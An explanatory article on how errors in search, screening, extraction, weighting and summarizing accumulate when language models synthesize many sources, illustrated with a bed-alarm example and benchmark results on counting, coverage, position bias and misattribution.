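# How Errors Compound When Language Models Synthesize Evidence from Many Sources

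## What evidence synthesis involves and how its errors add up

Evidence synthesis means drawing one overall conclusion from several sources that bear on the same question. Doctors and regulators depend on it because a single study rarely settles whether a treatment works or a product is safe. Its strictest form is the systematic review, which follows a written protocol for finding, selecting, extracting and weighing studies. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describes it as an attempt to collect all the evidence that fits criteria fixed in advance. Cochrane publishes reviews of health research and sets standards for them. *SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) cites a mean of 67.3 weeks per review. Because the work takes so long, people now hand parts of it, and sometimes all of it, to large language models, programs that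 learn from vast amounts of text to produce text on request. *PARIS* (2026), for example, presents a group of cooperating language-model agents that carries out a literature review from end to end.

In an invented example, an official in a health ministry must decide whether hospitals should buy bed alarms, sensors that alert a nurse when a patient at risk of falling gets up. The ministry's archive holds several thousand documents, and 40 of them report how falls changed after a ward installed the alarms. The official asks a model what these 40 reports show together. These numbers are realistic. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource* reports that a health review typically narrows thousands of publications, sometimes tens of thousands, to fewer than 50.

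### The stages and the error typical of each

Cochrane's *Performing the review (C24-C75)*, a list of standards for reviewers, covers searching for and selecting studies, collecting data, assessing bias, synthesizing the results, and rating the certainty of the evidence. A model still has to do the work of each stage, but it may do it all in one reply, with no visible boundaries between stages.

The first step is search, which typically errs by missing relevant sources. A query for "bed alarm" misses reports from wards where staff called the device an "exit sensor". Missing sources do the most harm when they lean toward the same conclusion. Lasserson and colleagues warn that a study's results can affect whether it can be found, as when a hospital never publishes a disappointing trial, and that limiting a search by language can also skew the evidence.

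Screening means deciding which of the documents found are relevant enough to include. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) describe their own review, in which the search returned 42,981 records. Reading titles and abstracts narrowed these to 1,819, the team obtained the full text of 1,012, and the final review included 888 papers. Wrongly excluding a document is the more serious error at this stage because few reviewers recheck the rejected documents. A wrongly included document takes some time to read, but a later stage can still remove it.

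Extraction means copying specific facts or numbers from each included source into a common form. How hard this is depends on what the form asks for. Zabaleta and Lin point out that a publication year is either right or wrong, while several different phrasings of a study's limitations may all be correct. Numerical results are difficult in another way, because a usable entry has to link the patients, the intervention, the outcome measured, the statistical method, the sample size, and the effect size. The entry can be wrong even when each of these items is correct on its own. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) names several such errors. In a role reversal, the model swaps the supposed cause and the outcome. In a numeric misattribution, it assigns a correct number to the wrong variable, for example by recording a 30% drop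 in night-time falls as a drop in injuries. Joshi and colleagues note that a model may also invent a plausible value because the form requires one, and their system checks whether a passage contains anything relevant before extracting from it.

Weighing means judging how much to trust each report. Reviewers look for bias in each study and then rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence, usually on the GRADE scale, which runs from very low to high. The usual mistake is to trust every report equally, so that one ward's own before-and-after count gets as much weight as a randomized trial in 20 hospitals.

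Aggregation combines what the reviewer read into a count, an estimate or a conclusion. When the results are numbers, the combination is a meta-analysis, and most methods for it, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, are variations on a weighted average:

combined effect = sum of (Yᵢ × Wᵢ) ÷ sum of Wᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the effect found in study i and Wᵢ is its weight. A common choice of weight is one divided by the square of the study's standard error, a measure of how uncertain its estimate is, so that large and precise studies count for more. The typical error is to count the studies instead of weighting them. "Thirty-one of 40 reports favour the alarms" gives a report from a 12-bed ward the same weight as a national trial. Prose answers often show no calculation. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues,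 2026) cautions that even when a general-purpose model does compute an average, its statistical settings are often unclear and hard to reproduce.

The last step is writing, where qualifications tend to get lost. For example, "fewer falls on two kinds of ward" becomes "fewer falls". Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reporting the review* that a team wastes the whole effort of a review if it does not report clearly what it did and found, because nobody else can then check or repeat the work.

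Human reviewers make all of these errors too, so Cochrane will not publish a review by one person and has at least two people select studies and extract data independently.

### Dropped sources, conflation and false consensus

Some failures can occur at almost any stage. One is a *dropped source*, a relevant source that was available to the model but that its synthesis doesn't reflect at all. Suppose nurses on one rehabilitation ward recorded more falls after the alarms were installed, and their report is among the 40. The model's answer mentions neither the ward nor any increase in falls.

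The official can discover that a report is missing only by checking the answer against the list of reports, because an answer based on 39 reports reads just like one based on 40. The usual measure of how much a synthesis includes is coverage, the share of relevant sources or of their main points that it represents.

*Conflation* is treating distinct studies, populations, outcomes or entities as one, or attributing one source's finding to another. For example, researchers at one hospital found fewer falls with alarms among patients over 80, and researchers at another found fewer injuries with alarms among patients of all ages. A model that conflates the two studies writes that alarms reduce injuries among patients over 80, which neither team found.

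Spot checks catch this less often than one might hope, because each part of the sentence comes from a real source and a reader who looks up the number will find it.

*False consensus* occurs when a synthesis reports agreement that its sources do not have, or agreement that rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Six of the 40 reports give a 25% reduction in falls, and the model presents this as agreement among six studies, but all six reports took the figure from the same trial at one hospital.

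Systematic reviewers have a rule against counting several reports of one study as several studies. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) states that the unit of a review is the study, not the report. Reports of the same study can be hard to identify, since two articles on one trial may share no authors and never cite each other. Li and colleagues suggest comparing registration numbers, sponsors, locations, dates and numbers of participants. A single report may also describe more than one study. Sources with a common origin are called dependent sources. They tend to be right or wrong together, so six of them may carry little more information than one.

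### Reading everything, summarizing in layers, retrieving passages

Which of these failures is likely depends partly on how the 40 reports reach the model. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often a little shorter than a word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists 1 million. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Forty reports of 25 pages each would fit easily, but 40 clinical study reports, the full trial records that drug companies submit to regulators, would not, because a single one can run to thousands of pages.

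If all 40 reports fit in the model's context window, the simplest method is to put them in at once. The model can then compare any passage with any other. But it may still miss information in a long input, which Joshi and colleagues list among the main obstacles to automated synthesis.

Models need to summarize longer collections in layers. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two common methods, which both start by splitting the text into chunks of, say, 2,048 tokens. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each chunk separately and then merges the summaries. In incremental updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it after each new chunk. With either method, the model writes its final answer from summaries and may never see the original reports side by side.

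*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) assumes that each merge has some chance of losing or inventing information. On that assumption, the number of times a summary is rewritten matters. If a model merges 40 summaries by adding them one at a time to a running summary, the earliest can be rewritten 39 times. If it merges them in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, no summary is rewritten more than six times. A weakness of this tree structure is that a detail invented at one layer looks like any other content at the next. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which assigns one agent to each document, adopts Ou and Lapata's remedy of replacing intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the original text when merging.

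With retrieval, the model doesn't have to read most of the text. A search program ranks documents by their relevance to the question, using shared words or a numerical representation of meaning, and a model summarizes the top of the list. *MSRS* (Phanse, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure retrieve-then-summarize. It suits questions with an answer in one place, but no single passage contains what 40 reports jointly show. If the program fetches 20 passages, each from one report, at least 20 reports contribute nothing, and the official may never learn which. Fetching more passages helps, but it fills the context window again.

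Joshi and colleagues use another design, which extracts records chunk by chunk into a database and reconciles them afterwards. The raw database contains many repeated and contradictory records. A second program groups the records that seem to concern the same thing and judges whether they are duplicates, complementary pieces, real conflicts, or apparent conflicts that come from different assumptions. Errors in that judgement can cause conflation, when the program wrongly merges records, or false consensus, when it misses a duplicate.

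### What a 2% error rate does to 40 sources

Suppose the model represents each report correctly with probability 0.98, and that an error in one report makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all 40 are correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 0.98⁴⁰, which is about 0.45. So the official has slightly worse than even odds of a faultless account. The probability of exactly one wrong report is about 36%, and of two or more about 19%. The result is sensitive both to the rate and to the number of sources:

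| Chance that each source is right | All of 10 right | All of 40 right | All of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 45% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 96% | 82% |

The 2% is an assumption, but it is close to a standard in use. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* describes CESAR, a Cochrane project to test AI tools on about 15 review updates. The project aims for a major-error rate of no more than 2% in extraction and drops a tool if its measured rate exceeds 3%. Flemyng adds that the field has no agreed definition of "good enough". It also matters what the 2% counts. If it applies to single figures, and each report supplies ten, then only 82% of reports will have no mistakes, and the chance that all 400 figures are right is about 3 in 10,000.

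Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A model that has trouble with scanned pages will have trouble with all the scanned reports, so its errors will occur together. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all 40 reports right or all 40 wrong, the chance of a faultless account rises to 98%, with a 2% chance that every report is wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is still 0.8, the same as when errors are independent.

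The 45% matters when one source can decide the answer to the official's question. Suppose the official wants to know whether an alarm has ever injured a patient, and a single report describes such an injury. If the model loses that report, its answer will be wrong even if it reads the other 39 perfectly. The chance of losing that particular report is only 2%, but a decision usually raises more than one question. As more of those questions depend on different single reports, the chance of getting every answer right falls towards 45%.

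The same errors may hardly matter for an average. If the official wants the mean change in falls and the model misreads one report by ten percentage points, a simple average over 40 reports moves by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to change any sensible purchasing decision.

### Errors that cancel, add up, multiply or share a direction

Errors cancel when they are independent and fall on either side of the truth equally often. Suppose the model misstates each of the 40 results by two points, up or down at random. The typical error of the average is then two divided by the square root of 40, about 0.3 points, and with 160 reports it would be half that. Statisticians call these errors random. YHEC's *Bias* (2016), an entry in a research glossary, describes random errors as averaging out over many repetitions.

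Errors in a list add up. If the official asks for a table with one row per report, the correct rows do not make up for the wrong ones. At a 2% error rate, the official can expect 0.8 wrong rows in a table of 40 and eight in a table of 400. The expected share of wrong rows is the same in both, but finding them takes more work in the longer table.

Errors compound across stages. A report influences the answer correctly only if every stage handles it correctly. If each of six stages does so with probability 0.98, a report comes through intact with probability 0.89, so about 35 of the 40 do. The same applies to layered summarizing. If each rewriting keeps a summary intact with probability 0.98, the summary is still intact after six rewritings with probability 0.89 and after 39 with probability 0.45. Later stages can also make an error larger. Tu and colleagues warn of a common extraction error,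 confusing the standard deviation, which describes how much individual patients differ, with the standard error, which describes how uncertain their average is. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. If someone enters the standard error in the field for the standard deviation, the software calculates a standard error ten times too small. A study's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its standard error, so this study gets 100 times too much weight. Among 40 studies that deserved equal weight, it would carry 72% of the total, and the final average would not reveal the mistake.

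Errors in the same direction don't average out. If the model overstates each reduction in falls by two points, because it uses the headline figure instead of the more cautious one further down, the average of 40 reports is two points too high, and so is the average of 160. An archived edition of Cochrane's handbook distinguishes bias, which gives the wrong answer on average however often a study is repeated, from imprecision, which scatters the answers around the right one. Adding sources makes a shared error more dangerous, because the calculated uncertainty shrinks around the wrong number and gives the official more reason to believe it. The following cases examine which of these patterns appears when a language model synthesizes the evidence.

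## Items and documents dropped from long inputs

A model can miss part of its input even when all of it fits in the context window. Some researchers measure this by having a model count a long list of simple items and checking its counts. Others have it summarize several documents and check which ones the summary covers.

### Counting thousands of simple items

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a counting test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses ten existing collections of labeled short texts, such as text messages marked as spam or not spam and news items sorted by topic. To build an input, the researchers choose a target length, estimate how many items of average length would fill 95% of it, draw a random mix of labels and sample items to match. Because the mix is random, a model can't guess the answer from the usual share of spam. Each item is shown with a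 date and a user number, but not its label. Input lengths double from about 1,000 tokens up to about 4 million. A text message with its date and user number averages 57 tokens, so an input of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 130 messages and one of 128,000 tokens holds more than 2,000.

The items have to be easy to classify because the aim is to test counting. The team therefore ran two fairly weak models on every item and removed the items that both got wrong, at most 0.64% of any collection.

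Oolong has three types of question. Counting questions concern the labels alone, for example which label is most common or how many messages are spam. User questions limit the count to messages from particular users. Timeline questions compare periods, such as the months before and after a given date. Most questions depend on nearly every line of the input.

An answer that names a label, a date, a user or a comparison is either right or wrong. Numeric answers earn partial credit:

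score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

Here y is the true count and ŷ is the model's answer. If 120 messages are spam and the model answers 123, it scores 0.75³, or about 0.42. An answer of 130 scores 0.06. Because the rule uses the absolute error, it penalizes the same percentage error more heavily as counts grow. A 2% error scores 0.75 when the true count is 50 (off by one) but 0.06 when it is 500 (off by ten).

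A second part of the test uses real conversation from transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game where dice decide whether the characters' actions succeed. Episodes last four to five hours, and their transcripts average 55,000 tokens. The correct answers come from fans who counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. A model receives between one and 24 transcripts and must answer questions such as how many rolls they contain. Transcripts are harder to split up than a list of messages because the players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened. The team also tested models without the transcripts to check whether they had memorized the fans' statistics. The best of three models got only 6 of 100 questions right in its best run.

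These are some of the scores, out of 100, in the revised version of the paper:

| Model | Items, 8K tokens | Items, 32K | Items, 128K | One episode, 55K | Three episodes, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
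| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 48 | 21 |

At 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50 on the lists of items. Nearly all the models accept at least 200,000 tokens, so the input fit within their limits. The stricter scoring of large counts explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Lumer and Paul (2026) used a sample of 199 Oolong questions in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, and 59 of them have numeric answers. If the full test has a similar mix, the scoring rule could account for at most 30 of the 39 points that GPT-5 lost between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

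Newer models still have this problem. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 lists of items in the Oolong format, and its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. On RULER, an older test in which models mostly look for planted facts, the same model scored between 0.93 and 0.95 at every length. Each Oolong score is based on only 30 questions, so small differences between lengths mean little, but the overall decline is large. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.4, may do better. Researchers were still using Oolong as a hard test in November 2026, when *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) included it with inputs of 262,144 tokens.

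### Why labelling and reasoning explain little

A model could get a count wrong because it mislabels items or because it fails to find them all and add them up. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues repeated the test with the correct label printed beside each item. Four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model than GPT-5, gained no more from the labels than GPT-5 did. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the relevant items and adding them up. A model could understand all 40 of the official's reports on bed alarms and still give the wrong total.

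Having a model reason for longer, by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, helped in some cases. The reasoning versions of Olmo, a family of open models, scored far above the ordinary versions on the lists of items. But when the team set GPT-5-nano to high instead of low reasoning effort, its scores improved only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. The team suspects that only shorter inputs leave the model enough room to write out a label for every item.

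Some models attempted the task but used up their allowance on reasoning before answering. At 256,000 tokens, this happened on 64% of the questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45% for Gemini 3 Pro. In a sample of 2,400 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, 56% contained no answer, and 27% included deliberation about whether the task was possible.

GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5 scores higher, but it also gave a wrong answer to about 46% of all the questions, compared with about 15% for GPT-5.2. Oolong scores both a refusal and a wrong count as zero, but someone relying on the answers would usually prefer the refusal, because a wrong count looks just like a right one.

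### Reading items one at a time

One objection to this test is that a program could show the model one item at a time, store each label and count the labels with ordinary code. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this would work in theory for the lists of items. They reply that people seldom use models this way and tend to upload a file and ask a question about it. That justifies the test as a measure of everyday use, but someone who can choose the method still needs to know how well the item-by-item method works.

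*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system that stores the long input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model at first sees only details such as the input's length and opening words. It then writes code that cuts the input into pieces, calls a model on each piece and saves the results in other variables. On 50 Oolong questions with 131,000 tokens of input, GPT-5 scored 44 when it read everything at once and between 56 and 58 with this system. When it could write code but couldn't call a model on the pieces, it scored 36. Code can count labels perfectly, but searching for particular words is a poor way to decide which label a message should have. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes the same limitation in the game transcripts, where a single agent with a small context window has to fall back on matching text or printing selected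 parts.

Lumer and Paul, who work at the consultancy PwC, went further and gave each piece to a separate agent with its own tools. A coordinating agent writes a script that starts the others in parallel, and the script combines their results. They compared this method with scores that Cao and colleagues had published for the same set of questions, with inputs ranging from 1,000 to 4 million tokens:

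| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input at once | GPT-5 | 59% |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64% |
| One coding agent | GPT-5 | 72% |
| Many agents reading pieces | GPT-5 | 81% |
| Many agents reading pieces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% |

This is strong evidence that splitting the work helps, since the first four rows use the same model. With GPT-5, the agents scored above 86% on questions about labels, users and comparisons but 69% on numeric ones. In a few cases, mostly with long inputs, the coordinating agent skipped the procedure and answered directly. Anyone who wants every item read should therefore check that the program did so, for example by comparing the number of stored results with the number of items.

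For the main experiment, Sandlund trained a version of the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to divide a document between copies of itself, each handling at most 8,000 tokens. To answer a counting question, each copy splits its range between two others until the pieces are small enough to read, and the copies then pass their counts back up to be combined. The system scored 0.61 at 10,000 tokens and 0.47 at 320,000, where its score was almost the same as that of GPT-5.4 given the whole input. Sandlund attributes part of the decline to labelling and merging errors that compound as documents get longer.

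Labelling errors can distort a count even if the model reads every item and the code adds up the labels correctly. Suppose 200 of 2,000 messages are spam and the model labels each message correctly with probability 0.98. On average, it will miss 4 spam messages and wrongly mark 36 ordinary ones as spam, so it will count 232, which is 16% too high. If half of the messages were spam, the two kinds of mistake would cancel on average. Counts of rare things are therefore likely to be too high. In this example, checking the 232 marked messages again would remove most of the excess.

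Splitting the work also costs more. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average cost of an Oolong question rose from $0.14 to $0.43 with the simplest recursive system. Sandlund found that Claude Opus 4.6, without special training, created huge trees of agents that cost $300 for a set of 100 questions, and then overcounted. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the recursive method with other models, also reports redundant calls and long delays.

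The game transcripts are a harder case for any method that reads only parts of a text. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool, code and up to five steps to find the relevant lines. With one transcript, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the whole text, and with two, it scored 18 points lower. Reports about bed alarms fall between the two kinds of material. A model can read each report separately and record what it found, but it has to compare the reports to discover that two describe the same trial.

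### Which documents a summary covers

A summary must leave things out, so researchers need a way to decide which omissions matter. DiverseSumm, a 2024 benchmark, uses questions whose answers differ between articles about the same news event. It contains 245 events with ten articles each. A summary covers a question if a reader could answer it correctly from the summary alone.

In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark to 100 questions per event, ten from each article, to measure coverage of each article. GPT-4o judged whether each summary answered each question. Human annotators agreed with it in 86% of the sampled cases on whether the summary contained an answer, and in 95% on whether the answer was correct.

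The team suspected that models choose content badly when they must choose and write at the same time, so their method separates these tasks. A model first breaks each article into key points, each stating one piece of information. A program then converts the key points into numerical representations of their meaning and calculates the similarity of each pair, producing a table with one row and one column per key point.

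The program selects from this table with a determinantal point process, a statistical model that favours varied selections. It gives each possible selection a probability proportional to the determinant of the matching part of the table. For two key points, where each has a similarity of 1 with itself and s with the other, the determinant is 1 − s². Two nearly identical points, with s = 0.9, get 0.19. Two that have little in common, with s = 0.1, get 0.99, so the program is about five times as likely to select exactly this pair. The number of key points selected depends on how much the articles repeat each other. The language model then turns the selected points into a summary.

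The expanded benchmark gave these results, as the share of questions that the summaries answered correctly:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten articles in one prompt | 27% | 48% | 42% | 22% |
| All key points in one prompt | 26% | 46% | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-4o selects key points | 38% | 54% | 51% | 31% |
| Determinantal point process | 38% | 55% | 55% | 32% |

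Most of the gain came from making selection a separate step. The statistical method added at most four points over asking GPT-4o to select. Extracting key points did almost nothing by itself, so the gain did not come from shorter input. For three of the models, the summaries were not significantly longer than before. Claude's summaries did differ in length, which may explain part of its gain.

Even the best method left 45% of the questions without a correct answer. It also treats repetition as redundancy, which is a weakness for evidence synthesis. If nine articles report one thing and the tenth contradicts them, the method may pick one key point for each view, so the summary mentions both without showing the nine-to-one split. Padmakumar and colleagues add that the selection doesn't account for how reliable each article is.

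How much important content a model drops also depends on how thinly that content is spread. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) tested eight open models on single long documents and measured how many of the facts in the key arguments reached the summary. In Canadian court decisions, sentences that state an issue, a reason or a conclusion make up under 8% of the text. The best model covered about 72% of these facts, while summaries written by people covered 98%. In scientific articles, where sentences with arguments make up 74% of the text, the best model came within a few points of the human summaries. A model that does well on documents that are relevant throughout may therefore still miss the one important paragraph in a long report.

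### Whether the order of documents matters

Early research suggested that models neglect the middle of a long input. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, traces this idea to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end. In that experiment, models had to find a single answer, but later studies have looked for the same effect in summaries.

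The positions covered best vary by model. When Padmakumar and colleagues put all ten articles in one prompt, GPT-4o covered the first articles best and Llama 3.1 covered the last ones best. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed a mild dip in the middle. Selecting key points before writing the summary raised coverage at every position and made it more even. Ma tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 sets of three articles about abortion, using all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. This effect was medium-sized for neutral articles and those supporting abortion rights, and smaller for articles opposing abortion rights. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency did not differ significantly.

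Larger effects appeared in summaries of European Parliament debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 debates of about 25 speeches each. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how well the reconstruction matched the original speech. If a summary leaves a speaker out, there is nothing to reconstruct. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. The small open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and omitted many in the middle entirely.

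GPT-5 showed the weakest position effect. The curve fitted to its scores gives about 0.50 for the first speaker, 0.42 for one in the middle and 0.40 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding values are 0.46, 0.18 and 0.22. The summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better and speakers of languages other than English worse.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on this bias, but changing the procedure flattened the curve for all five models. Each model first summarized every speech separately under fixed headings such as position, argument and proposal, then summarized all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally merged the results. For Claude Sonnet 4, the value for a speaker in the middle rose from 0.18 to 0.26, while that for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38, so the curve flattened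 partly because the opening speeches did worse. The intermediate step by theme was important, because when Phi-4 and Gemma 3 merged the separate summaries directly, they favoured the final speakers even more than before.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), however, concluded in *When Bigger Isn't Better* that position bias is no longer a severe problem. They had 13 open models summarize political news with the articles in random order or with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article first, and found no significant differences in quality or political balance.

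The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both this study and the one on parliamentary debates used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Length is a more likely reason. The news events had about four articles each and fewer than 5,000 words in total, so the input had little middle to neglect, and a summary of up to 512 tokens had room for something from every article. But Ma found an effect with only three articles, which suggests that the choice of measure matters too. Ma compared the summary with the article in each position. Huang and colleagues measured properties of the whole summary, such as the share of neutral sentences, the balance between political sides and the share of named people and organizations that it kept. These can stay the same even if a different article drops out each time the order changes. For example, the political balance may not change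 if the summary loses one left-wing article in one order and another left-wing article in the next.

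## Findings merged, credited to the wrong source or stretched

A summary can cover every source and still misstate what the sources found. It may conflate findings by merging two studies into one, crediting a finding to the wrong document, or applying a finding to people nobody studied.

### Checking an answer against all its sources

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built a test that looks for such errors. A search agent is a system in which a language model searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer with citations. The test compares the answer with all the pages the agent retrieved, in up to six checks, and stops at the first failure:

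1. The main claim cites a real page on the right topic.
2. At least two cited pages support the claim.
3. Those pages draw on at least two independent origins.
4. If the retrieved pages disagree, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If the pages agree, the answer keeps to the scope of what they report. If they disagree, it names which page takes which position.
6. If the pages disagree, the answer gives good reasons for preferring one side, such as authority or date, or admits that the evidence can't settle the matter.

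An answer's score is the number of the check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check. The score measures how well the answer fits its sources, not whether it is true.

When the sources agree, the fifth check looks for three errors. An overclaim goes beyond the evidence, for example by extending a result from patients with early-stage disease to all patients. An underclaim adds doubt to well-supported facts or narrows them without reason. A framing error changes the kind of claim a source makes, as when an answer treats a successful clinical trial as regulatory approval, or a forecast as an established fact. An overclaim can pass the first check because it cites a real page on the right topic.

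The team applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that an automatic test had already marked as correct. Only 85 passed every check. Another 85 failed the third because their sources shared one origin. Of the 90 answers that got far enough to be checked for misstating the scope of agreeing sources, nine (10%) failed. Answers failed more often when their sources conflicted. Of the 54 that reached the fourth check with conflicting pages, 32 blended them into one conclusion without mentioning the conflict, and another 16 mentioned it but didn't properly explain which page took which side.

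Three open models then wrote new answers from the same questions and pages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 4.1 out of 7, Qwen3-8B 2.9 and GPT-OSS-120B 2.4, compared with 4.5 for Yuanbao. The comparison favours Yuanbao because the team had selected its answers for correctness.

The researchers also tested whether models can detect these failures in other answers. They rewrote answers to produce each kind of failure, and after strong models and human experts had checked the results, 1,160 examples remained. A model had to work out which check, if any, each answer failed first. These are the shares of correct verdicts at the lowest and highest reasoning settings tested:

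| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 76% |
| Hy3 | 64% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 22% |

GLM-5.3-Flash did best, with 87% at its highest setting. Training on similar examples helped more than size did, raising the small model Qwen3-4B from 38% to 84%. Even after training, Qwen3-4B was weakest at recognizing overclaims, underclaims and framing errors, scoring 0.71 out of 1. It scored 0.98 at judging whether an answer had attributed a disagreement properly.

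When the team used the trained model to reward Qwen3-8B for better use of its sources, the average score of its answers rose from 2.8 to 4.2, but only 10% of the answers passed every check, up from 5%. The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service. The table covers only open models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 helped validate the examples.

### Treating two people or studies as one

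The simplest cause of a wrong merge is a shared name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list different people, places and works with the same name. For one question, about the state where Judge Day was born, the documents describe three judges of that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer matches each state with a judge's full name, while a merged answer gives several states without showing which judge was born in which.

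GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the rate was about 20 percentage points lower. The researchers read 600 outputs and found none that swapped two people's answers, though the models tended to leave out the details that distinguish one person from another.

Newer models handle shared names well if they have enough context. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests five models on historical people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in several languages and scripts. In five of the test items, two different people have identical names. Given only the names, every model got all five wrong, as expected, since nothing in the names distinguishes the two people. Given evidence from the historical sources, such as dates, relatives and political setting, no model merged any of these pairs, though one declined to decide in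 one case.

Context can also mislead models. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet judged whether each of 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to one person. They agreed with high confidence on seven matches, one of which was wrong. Both models merged Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two different researchers who share coauthors. Using a second model didn't catch the error because the shared coauthors misled both. Two trials of bed alarms at one hospital could look alike in the same way if they had the same authors, wards and devices.

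When a model is unsure whether two entries are the same, whether it should merge them depends on which mistake does more harm. *AutoOntic* (2026), a system that turns text into a network of facts, instructs its model to keep doubtful entries apart, because a wrong merge destroys two entries while a missed merge leaves both intact. Two names count as the same only if every statement about one is true of the other, so "Nobel Prize" and "Nobel Prize in Physics" stay separate. This approach suits a database of names, but in evidence synthesis a missed merge also does harm, because it counts the same patients twice.

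### Crediting a finding to the wrong document

In *From Single to Multi*, an early study of errors in multi-document summaries, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write bulleted summaries of one subtopic from sets of two to ten documents. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations that other researchers had generated from known facts, so the team could compare each bullet point with the facts that belonged in the summary. By this measure, which is easy to misread, up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries was "hallucinated".

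The 75% covers every bullet point that matched none of the expected facts, including true statements that were off topic or too vague. To identify the errors, the team checked more than 700 bullet points by hand, all from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors and none of GPT-4o's. Most errors were bullet points that added no information or ignored the instructions. The models also often wrote a summary when there was nothing to report. GPT-4o did so 44% of the time when the documents didn't discuss the subtopic at all.

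When the team asked for only the facts that two documents shared, the models often included facts found in just one. These made up 59% to 67% of all errors in the news summaries. A reader would believe that both sources confirm such a fact when only one contains it.

That study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones. The Yuanbao audit suggests that a similar problem persists in 2026, since the answers were correct but had faults in how they used their sources.

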